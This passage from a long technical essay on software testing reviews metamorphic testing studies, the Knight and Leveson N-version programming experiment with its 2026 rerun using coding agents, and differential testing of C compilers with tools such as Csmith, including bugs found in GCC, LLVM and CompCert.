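The weakest sets of relations in the student experiment tended to concern the same property of the program, like doubling and tripling the roads. Liu and colleagues therefore asked four experienced assessors to group the relations by similarity. They then compared choosing a given number of relations, each from a different group, with choosing the same number at random.

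Choosing from different groups worked better overall. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, it significantly raised the average number of faults detected and made that number more consistent between selections. But with the four assessors' results pooled, the average didn't improve significantly for the nearest-points or knapsack programs. The paper reports significance tests but not how many extra faults the varied selections caught, so the practical gain could be small.

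Whether two relations are similar is also subjective. One assessor sorted the 16 relations for the nearest-points program into 4 groups and another into 10. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a diversity metric in *MUT Model* to replace such judgements.

*On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities of Test Case Executions* found that relations detect more faults when the source and follow-up inputs make the program execute differently. If both runs go through the same steps, a fault may distort both outputs in the same way, and the relation will still hold.

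Liu and colleagues use a mathematical analogy to explain why a handful of relations can catch so many faults. Suppose a program should compute one polynomial but computes another, and neither has a degree above 5. The two can agree on at most 5 inputs, so if there are a million possible inputs, a random one will almost certainly expose the difference. Each extra check makes missing the fault even less likely. However, the analogy overstates how well metamorphic testing works, because each check on the polynomial compares the output with a known correct value, while a relation only compares the program's outputs with each other. The copy that counts every road twice is wrong on every journey and still passes all four shortest-path relations, however many maps the tester tries.

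### Real faults in well-studied programs

Before seeding any faults for the student experiment, Liu and colleagues checked the relations on the original programs and found three real faults. Two were in the knapsack program, which came from a published Java library, and one was in the matrix program. One line of the knapsack program added an item's weight where it should have added its profit. The matrix program set the wrong entry of a list to 1. Of the 22 relations for the matrix program, 17 exposed its fault. Of the 27 for the knapsack program, 11 exposed one fault and 19 exposed the other. Liu and colleagues fixed all three faults before they measured anything.

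The faults in the Siemens suite, a set of seven small C programs used to compare testing methods, surprised researchers more because they had studied the suite repeatedly for twenty years. Chen and colleagues report in their 2018 review that metamorphic testing revealed new faults in three of the programs: `print_tokens`, which splits text into symbols, and `schedule` and `schedule2`, which decide the order in which waiting tasks run. The faults were found in two separate studies of fault localisation, the task of working out which lines of a program cause a failure.

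Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing*, explain that the oversight happened because earlier methods had not tested properties that link several inputs. They conclude that thorough testing needs more than one point of view, not that metamorphic testing is better than those methods.

The way researchers use benchmarks probably contributed as well. In experiments with seeded faults, they commonly treat the original program as the oracle. If the original already contains a fault, every altered copy inherits it, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it. A metamorphic relation can still reveal the fault because it doesn't depend on the original being right.

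A follow-up input can help even when a more direct check is available, as a fault in Tigress shows. Tigress is a tool that rewrites C programs to make them hard to read without changing what they do. In *Metamorphic Testing for Cybersecurity*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues gave it a program that subtracts 10 from i if i is greater than j, and otherwise adds 10. Their follow-up program reversed the condition and swapped the two actions, so it should behave identically. But Tigress had changed the comparison so that it was always true. With i and j both set to 1,000, the first rewritten program printed 990 and the second printed 1,010.

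The relation exposes the fault whatever the values of i and j, because the two rewritten programs always do opposite things. The obvious alternative is to run a program before and after rewriting and compare the outputs. For the first program, that test exposes the fault only if i is less than or equal to j, because otherwise the faulty version happens to take the correct branch.

Chen and colleagues tested four obfuscators on 500 random programs and found problems in all of them, with different relations detecting different kinds of problem. In one example, Obfuscator-LLVM produced programs with inconsistent outputs, but the source program used a variable before giving it a value. C doesn't define the result in that case, so many engineers would call this a false alarm.

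### Doubts about the measurements

Seeded faults may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. The tool in the student experiment made only one simple change to each copy of a program. The three real faults in the knapsack and matrix programs were similarly small, which is mildly reassuring. But the fault in the gene simulator GNLab was a badly chosen formula, and a tool that swaps one operator for another is unlikely to produce a fault like that. The experiment also didn't test for mistakes of this kind, because Liu and colleagues checked the specifications carefully before giving them to the students.

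The oracle could also have missed faults, because Liu and colleagues accepted each original program as correct once it satisfied all the students' relations. Any fault that violated none of the relations would have stayed in the original and all its copies without counting against metamorphic testing. The scores therefore measure how well the relations detect new changes to a program, and could overstate how well they detect faults that were there from the start.

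The programs were also small. The longest had 929 lines, compared with roughly 750,000 for each seismic package. Liu and colleagues chose programs that students could understand within a day, and they expect a system with many functions to need more relations. They also stress that testers need to know the subject. The students had already studied the relevant algorithms, but three hours of training would not prepare them to write relations for a climate model.

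The people evaluating metamorphic testing often devise the relations themselves, and they may favour ones they expect to work. The student experiment largely avoids this problem, but its trainers were co-authors, including Tsong Yueh Chen, who introduced metamorphic testing. Chen also co-wrote the reports on the Siemens faults and on Tigress. Segura and colleagues counted Chen as an author of 44 of the 119 metamorphic testing papers they surveyed. The results may still be right, but replications by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

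### How testers find relations

Most testers find relations by thinking about what the program should do. Working this way, the students produced on average two to six valid relations each per program, and 11 of the 110 distinct relations they proposed were invalid. A trainer who knew the specification could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute just by reading it.

Testers can also combine relations. In the shortest-path example, a tester could double the length of every road and reverse the journey in a single follow-up, then check that the new distance is twice the old one. The copy that leaves out the first road returns 4 instead of 6, and the copy that starts at 1 returns 11 instead of 12. The combined relation catches both faults with one follow-up run, while the separate relations needed two. Chen and Tse report that theorists have found conditions under which such a combination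 detects more faults per run than its parts. Chen and Tse also expect choosing relations to become as basic a task in testing as choosing inputs.

Computers can also search for relations. GenMorph, the tool that Ayerdi and colleagues built for Java methods, evolves candidate relations over many rounds and favours those with few false alarms and few missed faults. For 18 of 23 methods, it found relations that detected more than 20% of the seeded faults, which is a low bar. The relations were more useful as a supplement to automatic test generators. They improved the fault detection of Randoop on 7 of the 23 methods and of EvoSuite on 14. GenMorph handles only true-or-false values, numbers and ordered sequences, so it couldn't produce a relation about maps and roads.

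Language models don't have this restriction. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that either test language models with metamorphic relations or use language models to help with metamorphic testing. In the second group, researchers have used models to propose relations from requirements, documentation and source code, and to write the code that turns a source input into a follow-up input. Some have built agents that repeatedly run the tests, examine the results and refine the relations.

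A model can propose relations far faster than a student, but someone still has to decide which are valid. If one in ten were invalid, as with the students, a batch of 1,000 would contain 100 that could raise false alarms on a correct program. Discarding every relation that the existing program violates would be quick, but it assumes that the program is correct. On the original matrix program, this filter would have discarded the 17 of 22 valid relations that exposed the fault.

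## The Launch Interceptor experiments: do independent programs fail independently?

The number of faults that differential testing misses depends largely on whether the programs fail independently. Engineers have also relied on this assumption of independence to keep systems running. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write N programs, called versions, from one specification. Every version runs on every input, and a voter passes on the majority's output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, each pair fails together on one input in a million. There are three pairs, so the vote goes wrong on about three inputs in a million.

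In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then, the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the outputs differed. Supporters of multi-version programming also proposed running two versions on large numbers of test inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed, a method now called differential testing.

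### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 radar echoes, as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results according to rules also given in the input. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, counting the intermediate results.

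Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Most had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished version then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a new set for every version, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They also supplied a function for comparing numbers to limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't count as failures.

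All 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs, which took 15 computers from May to September 1984. The experimenters took the correct answers from a 28th program, which came from an earlier study and had already run on several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the 28th program's. The experimenters estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such unusual radar events.

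Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

### Expected and observed failures

Versions that fail independently will still sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so the experimenters needed to know how often to expect this. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which version i failed. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

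P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = Σ pᵢ · P₀ / (1 − pᵢ).

Each term in the sum is P₀ with version i's chance of success replaced by its chance of failure. The probability that two or more versions fail together is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. The published failure counts give P₀ = 0.981165 and P₁ = 0.018708, which leaves 0.000127, or about 127 inputs in a million. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) arrives at the same figure.

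Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed. If the versions failed independently, the expected count would be about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher (z = 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

The discrepancy is even larger for some pairs of versions. In the table, the first version of each pair comes from Virginia and the second from California. The expected number is the product of the two failure counts divided by a million.

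| Versions | Failures of each | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 failed on every input that made version 8 fail, although their programmers worked on opposite sides of the country. The failures of versions 6 and 22, however, were close to independent.

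The failure counts are less discouraging for differential testing than the z-score. At least one version failed on 16,461 inputs. On 15,206 of these, only one version failed, so comparing it with any other version would have exposed the failure. However, more than half of these single-version failures came from version 22, which failed most often.

### Mistakes that several programmers made

The experimenters traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this is safe between 0 and 180 degrees, because a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But near 0 degrees the cosine hardly changes. The cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees are 0.9999985 and 0.9999939, so a comparison that keeps four digits treats them as equal. The supplied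 comparison function also had limited precision, so borderline cases came out wrong. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of it.

The other shared fault that Knight and Leveson describe was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which some conditions require. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, this angle is 0 degrees when that point is at an end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer checked only for 0. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. The counts differed because the two programs used different algorithms elsewhere.

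The experimenters blame the first fault on a weak grasp of numerical analysis and the second on a weak grasp of geometry. Neither came from an unclear specification. Experience offered little protection, since the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version that shared several faults with other versions.

Susan Brilliant and John Knight later asked what these overlaps mean for a tester who compares versions without a reference program. They first expected to reject this method as dangerous, according to their report in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987). But faults that caused identical failures on exactly the same inputs were very rare. More often, two faults caused failures on some of the same inputs, and each also caused failures on other inputs by itself. Those separate failures make the versions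 disagree, so a tester who runs enough inputs should eventually find both faults.

### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why versions should fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose version would fail on input x. Now pick two programmers at random. On a fixed input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the program meets in use gives

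P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs between inputs. The first term, E[θ]², is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose every programmer handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and one programmer in ten fails on each of the rest. A random version then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and independence predicts that two versions fail together on one input in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or 100 in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that one version's failure is evidence that the input is difficult. In this example it is proof, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%.

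In the model, adding versions also makes a wrong majority less likely on inputs where fewer than half of programmers fail, but more likely where more than half fail. With θ(x) = 0.6, one version is wrong 60% of the time and a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions, each failing on one input in 5,000, would bring the failure probability of the vote below one in a billion. The answer was five if versions failed independently, and 17 with the spread of difficulty they thought plausible. They had to assume that spread because no data existed.

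One possible remedy is to make different things difficult for different teams, for instance by requiring them to use different languages or methods. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of the model, due to Littlewood and Miller, in which methods A and B have their own difficulty functions. Two versions, one from each method, fail together with probability

E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

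The last term, the covariance, is negative if inputs that are difficult under one method tend to be easy under the other. Two versions, one written by each method, would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But finding out whether this is true for a new project would require many versions written by each method.

Ordinary testing also can't show that very reliable versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, once in ten million hours, engineers could test the system for a hundred years and would probably never see a shared failure. An experiment like the 1986 one can refute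 independence when shared failures are frequent, but it can't confirm it at the reliability that aircraft need.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. In 1990, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics often objected that the students had worked carelessly and that 200 acceptance inputs were too few, so a more disciplined process would have removed the shared faults. The reply points out that the programmers also tested their own versions, and that the average version failed on only 0.07% of inputs. In an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis at UCLA, the average was 27%, although those test inputs may have been deliberately difficult. More testing might not have removed the shared faults. A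 separate study by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as programmers.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to give programmers much room for different designs. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages for a later UCLA experiment with flight-control software. According to the reply, the longer specification left programmers less freedom because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values. The programs were small in both experiments.

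Joseph objected to the definition of failure. If two versions fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, a voter can notice the disagreement, so he didn't count this as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that was supposed to keep working has still failed. The distinction matters more to a tester than to a pilot, because a tester can investigate any disagreement. The 1,255 coincident failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where comparing the failed versions would have shown nothing wrong.

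Finally, the critics said that their own later experiment had produced different results, with only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But Knight and Leveson found no statistical test of independence in the published reports. Counting identical faults is no substitute for one, because faults in unrelated parts of the code can cause failures on the same input, as they sometimes did in Knight and Leveson's programs. The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position came from a NASA experiment with 20 versions, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Its investigators, who included Kelly, also rejected independence.

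Knight and Leveson's 1986 conclusion was narrower than many of its critics assumed. They wrote that the programs did not fail independently on this particular problem, and that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions. They advised against relying on it in life-critical systems until more evidence was available.

### Whether voting still pays

Voting helped considerably in the 1986 data despite the shared failures. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculate that a majority vote among three versions failed on 0.0037% of inputs on average, 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

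Les Hatton, who had compared the seismic packages, argued that even the smaller gain was worth having. In the abstract of *N-version design versus one good version* (1997), he concludes that several versions are more reliable than one "good" version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. On this argument, a company with a fixed budget should pay for three ordinary programs rather than one excellent one.

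This depends on how the gain from voting changes as the versions improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst versions from the 1986 data one at a time, the gain fluctuated but tended to grow, as Hatton would expect. With the 20 NASA versions, by contrast, the gain ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold under six simulated conditions and was smallest where the single versions were most reliable. A designer can't tell in advance which pattern a new project will follow. Some groups of three in the 1986 data were also less reliable than some single versions, which the average gain doesn't show.

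Airbus used separately developed software on the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

### The same task for coding agents

Cost was always a major obstacle, and language models have largely removed it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, language models with tools to write, run and correct programs. Five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, ran 23 models between them. Each combination of system and model received the original specification and wrote one program in each of three languages, Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs. Most of the rest produced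 no usable program or crashed at once. The models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have since been superseded.

The experimenters wrote their own reference program, checked it with 82 unit tests, and ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.2).

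Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle is larger. For the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 4 and the circumcircle has a radius of 8.5. If the limit is 5, the points fit, but these programs report that they don't.

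Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This is a good explanation for two conditions about angles. A program can measure an angle from either side, and with the limited-precision comparison function the two measurements can give different answers near a threshold, much as the cosines did in 1986. The explanation is less convincing for the circle error, because a requirement that points fit inside a circle doesn't suggest that the circle has to pass through them.

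Using different languages and agents did little to prevent shared failures. In 121 of the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs came from different agent systems in 87 of those pairs and were in different languages in 81. Changing the language didn't make the circle easier to get right. The models' training data also overlapped, so the agents were less independent than the use of five systems suggests. Language models share errors in other tasks too.

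These pairs are a serious problem for differential testing. Another 351 pairs consist of two programs that never failed. If programs that failed on the same inputs also gave the same wrong outputs, which is likely when they share a mistake and the outputs are true or false, a tester would have seen 472 pairs agree on all one million inputs. About a quarter of those pairs would have contained two faulty programs. Brilliant and Knight had found such exact matches to be very rare among the students' faults.

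### Why three-version voting stopped at 131 failures

Ron and colleagues also tested voting with every possible group of three programs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. If the programs had failed independently, however, a group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs on average.

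The published counts and overlaps allow a reconstruction of where the failures lay:

| Number of programs | Failures of each |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0 |
| 16 | 419, on the same inputs |
| 1 | 969, including those 419 |
| 1 | 10,469, including those 419 |
| 2 | 10, on the same inputs |
| 1 | 435, shared with no other program |

On this reading, 18 programs failed together on 419 inputs, most likely because of the circle error. A vote among three programs gives the wrong result on those inputs whenever at least two of them belong to the 18. The 18 programs form 153 pairs, and each pair can be joined by any of the 30 other programs, which makes 4,590 groups. Another 816 groups contain only programs from the 18, so the vote goes wrong in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups.

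The paper reports that 11,844 groups never failed, so 5,452 did. The missing 46 groups contain both of the programs that shared ten failures, plus any one of the other 46 programs. The average also fits:

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99,

which is the figure that Ron and colleagues report.

Voting removed every failure that occurred in only one program but left the shared ones. Much of the apparent gain came from outvoting the one program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the average number of failures would be 173 for a single program and 123 for a group of three, an improvement of less than a third. The chance of having no failures rose from 56% for a single program to 68% for a group of three.

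In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ(x) on the 419 inputs is 18/48, or 0.375. Since this is below one half, adding voters would help, but slowly. A majority would be wrong 32% of the time with three programs drawn from a large population with this difficulty, and 28% of the time with five. If the circle error had affected 25 of the 48 programs, adding voters would have made the result worse.

### Rerunning one program on altered inputs

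Another approach keeps the program and changes the input. Paul Ammann and Knight, whose study also appears in Knight's report, called this data diversity. They had noticed that programs often fail only on a small region of inputs, so a slight change to the input may avoid the failure. In their "retry block", a program runs once and an acceptance test checks the output. If the output fails, the system re-expresses the input in an equivalent form and runs the same program again. Alternatively, the system can run several copies of the program on slightly different inputs and choose an output by vote.

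This uses a metamorphic relation in a running system. Radar measurements are imprecise, so moving each point by less than the measurement error should still give an acceptable answer. Ammann and Knight tried the retry block on seven faults from the 1986 programs. They moved each point by 0.01 in a random direction, on coordinates that ran from −40 to 40. A single retry eliminated the failures from four of the faults. For the other three, 59%, 90% and 98% of the failures remained. Moving the points by 0.1 and allowing three retries reduced these figures to 3%, 7% and 75%.

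These results assume a perfect acceptance test, one that recognises every wrong output. Testers in this field usually lack such an oracle. A vote among copies doesn't need one, but the vote fails if most of the altered inputs still trigger the fault.

Small shifts in the points would rarely reveal the circle error. Moving the point (4, 1) by 0.1 leaves the circumcircle's radius above 7, so the program still wrongly rejects a limit of 5. A better relation for this problem is that if three points fit inside a circle, they must still fit after one of them moves to a position inside the triangle. The points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 4) have a circumcircle of radius 4, so a program with the circle error correctly accepts a limit of 5. When the third point moves to (4, 1), the same program rejects that limit. This violation exposes the fault without a second program, even if every available version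 contains the same mistake.

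## C compilers checked against one another

Testers rarely need to write a second C compiler for a differential test, because companies and open-source projects have already written several that are meant to follow the same published standard. A faulty compiler may crash, or it may miscompile a program, silently translating valid source code into machine code that behaves wrongly. Miscompilation is harder to notice than a crash because programmers usually look for the mistake in their own code.

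### From random characters to realistic programs

McKeeman's group tested compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DIGITAL), and later at Compaq. A C compiler rejects most strings of random characters almost immediately, so they exercise very little of its code. McKeeman describes seven levels of test input that reach progressively deeper into the compiler:

| Level | Test input | Result |
|---|---|---|
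| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed because a line was too long |
| 2 | Valid C words and symbols in random order | One compiler crashed on the number `1E1000` |
| 3 | Grammatically correct programs | One compiler rejected the valid expression `1==1==1` |
| 4 | Programs that also declare every variable and use types correctly | Some ran, so the group could compare outputs |
| 5 | Programs that meet every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most ran, but many stopped at a division by zero |
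| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | Differences in output were more likely to be real bugs |
| 7 | Programs built around a model that the tester wrote | The programs printed more results and looked more like real code |

To generate grammatical programs, the group wrote the grammar of C as a list of rules and gave each rule a probability. The generator started with a symbol for a whole program and kept replacing symbols using randomly chosen rules until only C code was left.

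Other scripts ran the tests and saved four kinds, each in its own directory: tests that crashed DIGITAL's compiler, tests it never finished compiling, tests where only some of the compiled programs stopped abnormally, and tests where all the programs finished but printed different results. The scripts discarded the rest, including tests that crashed a rival's compiler, because finding rivals' bugs wasn't the aim.

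The system exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the comparison compilers, but DIGITAL's own developers still disliked it. They already had a backlog of customer complaints and objected that nobody would write such strange programs. One test with 10,000 nested parentheses set off a chain of failures that brought down a shared server. McKeeman thought the developers had a point and quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who told the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman recommended differential testing mainly for software with few known bugs, and only where the developers wanted the results.

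There is still a mismatch between the bugs machines find and the bugs developers fix. *PROBE* (2026) tested coding agents based on ten language models on whole software repositories. The best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and most of the real bugs the agents found were not among those.

### How Csmith tests a compiler

Csmith, a program generator from the University of Utah, made differential testing of C compilers far more productive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe a test as follows:

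1. Csmith invents some data types and starts writing a function, choosing each piece of code at random from a grammar for a large part of C.
2. Before keeping a piece, Csmith checks that it can't make the program's result ambiguous. If it might, Csmith discards the piece and tries another.
3. Csmith adds code that prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of the program's global variables (other than pointers, which hold memory addresses).
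4. A script compiles the program with several compilers and runs each compiled version.
5. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has a bug. With three or more compilers, the majority suggests which one.

Nobody knows in advance what the checksum should be. About 10% of the programs never seem to finish, so the script also sets a time limit.

Many of the bugs that Csmith finds are in the optimizer, the part of a compiler that rewrites code to make it faster. An optimizer checks that a change is safe before rewriting an expression, and errors in these checks were the most common source of the bugs. For example, a version of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, simplified "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. The rewrite would have been safe if 0 were less than −3, and the check passed because LLVM compared the two as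 unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into 4,294,967,293.

### Undefined behaviour

A difference between checksums is evidence of a bug only if the program has one correct result. Many C programs don't, as in this function:

```c
int is_bigger(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

Suppose a C function returns the result of `x + 1 > x`, where `x` is an `int`. On most computers, the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647. If `x` has that value, adding 1 overflows, and the C standard doesn't say what should happen. One compiler might produce code that wraps round to −2,147,483,648 and returns 0, for false. Another might assume that `x + 1` is always greater than `x` and produce code that returns 1 without doing the addition. Both compilers follow the standard, so reporting the difference as a bug would be a false alarm.

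The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and a program that runs into any of them has no guaranteed meaning. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options and needn't choose consistently. For example, if a function call has two arguments, the compiler may calculate either one first. The order affects the result if both calculations change the same variable.

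McKeeman's group looked for such problems only after two compilers disagreed. It replaced each arithmetic operation with a function that checked for violations, reran the test, and discarded it if a check failed. Csmith instead avoids them while writing the program:

- It gives variables a value when it declares them.
- It puts arithmetic that might overflow inside "wrapper" functions that check the numbers first.
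- It keeps array positions within bounds, for example by taking the remainder after division by the array's length.
- It tracks which variables each piece of code may read or change, and rejects combinations where the order would matter.
- It tracks where each pointer may lead, so that the program never follows one to a variable that no longer exists.

Csmith's programs can depend on a further 114 choices that the standard leaves to each compiler, such as the size of an `int`, because realistic C programs depend on them too. Testers therefore compare only compilers that make the same relevant choices.

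Avoiding ambiguity also limits what the test can find. Taking the remainder of the smallest `int` divided by −1 wasn't explicitly undefined in the 1999 standard, but most compilers treated it as undefined. Csmith avoids the operation, so it can't show whether the compilers all misread the standard on this point.

### More than 325 bugs and no wrong majority

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. They found both crashes and miscompilations in every compiler, and within a few hours in each commercial one. Of the bugs, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC, the other major open-source C compiler. GCC's developers classified 25 of the 79 as release-blocking, their highest priority. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries.

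Some of the bugs affected ordinary programmers. In at least eight cases, application developers independently reported a miscompilation that Csmith had already found. Twenty-three of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even at the lowest optimization level, so turning off the optimizer, a common precaution, would not have avoided them.

In a one-week comparison that its developers ran, Csmith found 86 distinct compiler crashes, while the best older generator found 33 and McKeeman's found 9. GCC's own test suite exercised 75.1% of the compiler's code, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this only to 75.6%. This suggests that most of the bugs were in code the suite already ran, and that triggering them took unusual combinations of features.

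Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, let alone a majority agree on one. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs are in the optimizer, which works on an internal version of the program, and each compiler has its own internal format. Knight and Leveson did find shared faults, but those came from the Launch Interceptor programmers' mistakes about geometry, which was the same for all of them.

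This is good evidence that optimizers fail in different ways, but it doesn't cover all of C, because the 2011 version of Csmith left out floating-point numbers, strings and functions that take a variable number of arguments. Compiler writers could well misread the standard's rules for these features in the same way.

The choice of compilers to compare also matters. In one early example, the version of GCC supplied with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. The error occurred at every optimization level, so comparing output across levels would not have revealed it. The standard version of GCC, without Ubuntu's many changes, compiled the same code correctly.

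### Testing a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers used a computer to check a mathematical proof that most of its steps preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six miscompilation bugs in its front end, which reads the source code and which the proof didn't cover. One was in this expression:

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison should always give 1 (true). CompCert returned 0 because it treated the comparison as unsigned, which makes −1 a very large number. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

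Two other bugs came from the description of the target processor that the proof relied on. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The description omitted this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, to reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject this one, so the bug didn't silently produce a faulty program.

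Csmith found no errors in CompCert's optimizer, which the proof covered, whereas most of the bugs it found in GCC were in the optimizer. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could no longer find any miscompilation, despite about six years of processor time spent testing it. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, although a proof is only as reliable as its description of C and the processor.

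Axon, a verified compiler written by a coding agent, had similar weaknesses. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested it by running random sequences of processor instructions both on a real processor and in the mathematical model that Axon's proofs relied on. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. After five repairs, the next 4,600 sequences ran without failures. One defect was again a number too large for its instruction. Another was in the model, which put negative floating-point numbers in the wrong order, so the proofs held for the model but not for the real processor.

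### Reducing a failing program to a few lines

Large test programs find more bugs. Csmith worked best with programs averaging 81 kilobytes, far too long for a developer to check by hand. A tester therefore has to reduce the program to a short one that still triggers the miscompilation before reporting it.

McKeeman's group automated the reduction of failing test programs with 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or replacing a variable with 1. After each change, a script reran the test, keeping the change if the failure remained and reversing it otherwise. The process stopped when a full round of attempts changed nothing. It typically cut 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

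Reduction can easily introduce undefined behaviour. If the script deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, the compiled programs may print different results without any compiler being wrong. The script keeps the change because the outputs still differ, even though the original bug may be gone. Yang and colleagues found that the automatic tools available in 2011 produced programs that were "small but useless" for this reason, so they did part of the work by hand.

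Later testers combined C-Reduce, an automatic reducer, with tools that detect undefined behaviour. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, used this approach and give an example from GCC. The reduced program depends on one expression:

`-~(b * ~(0 != 5)) + 2147483647`

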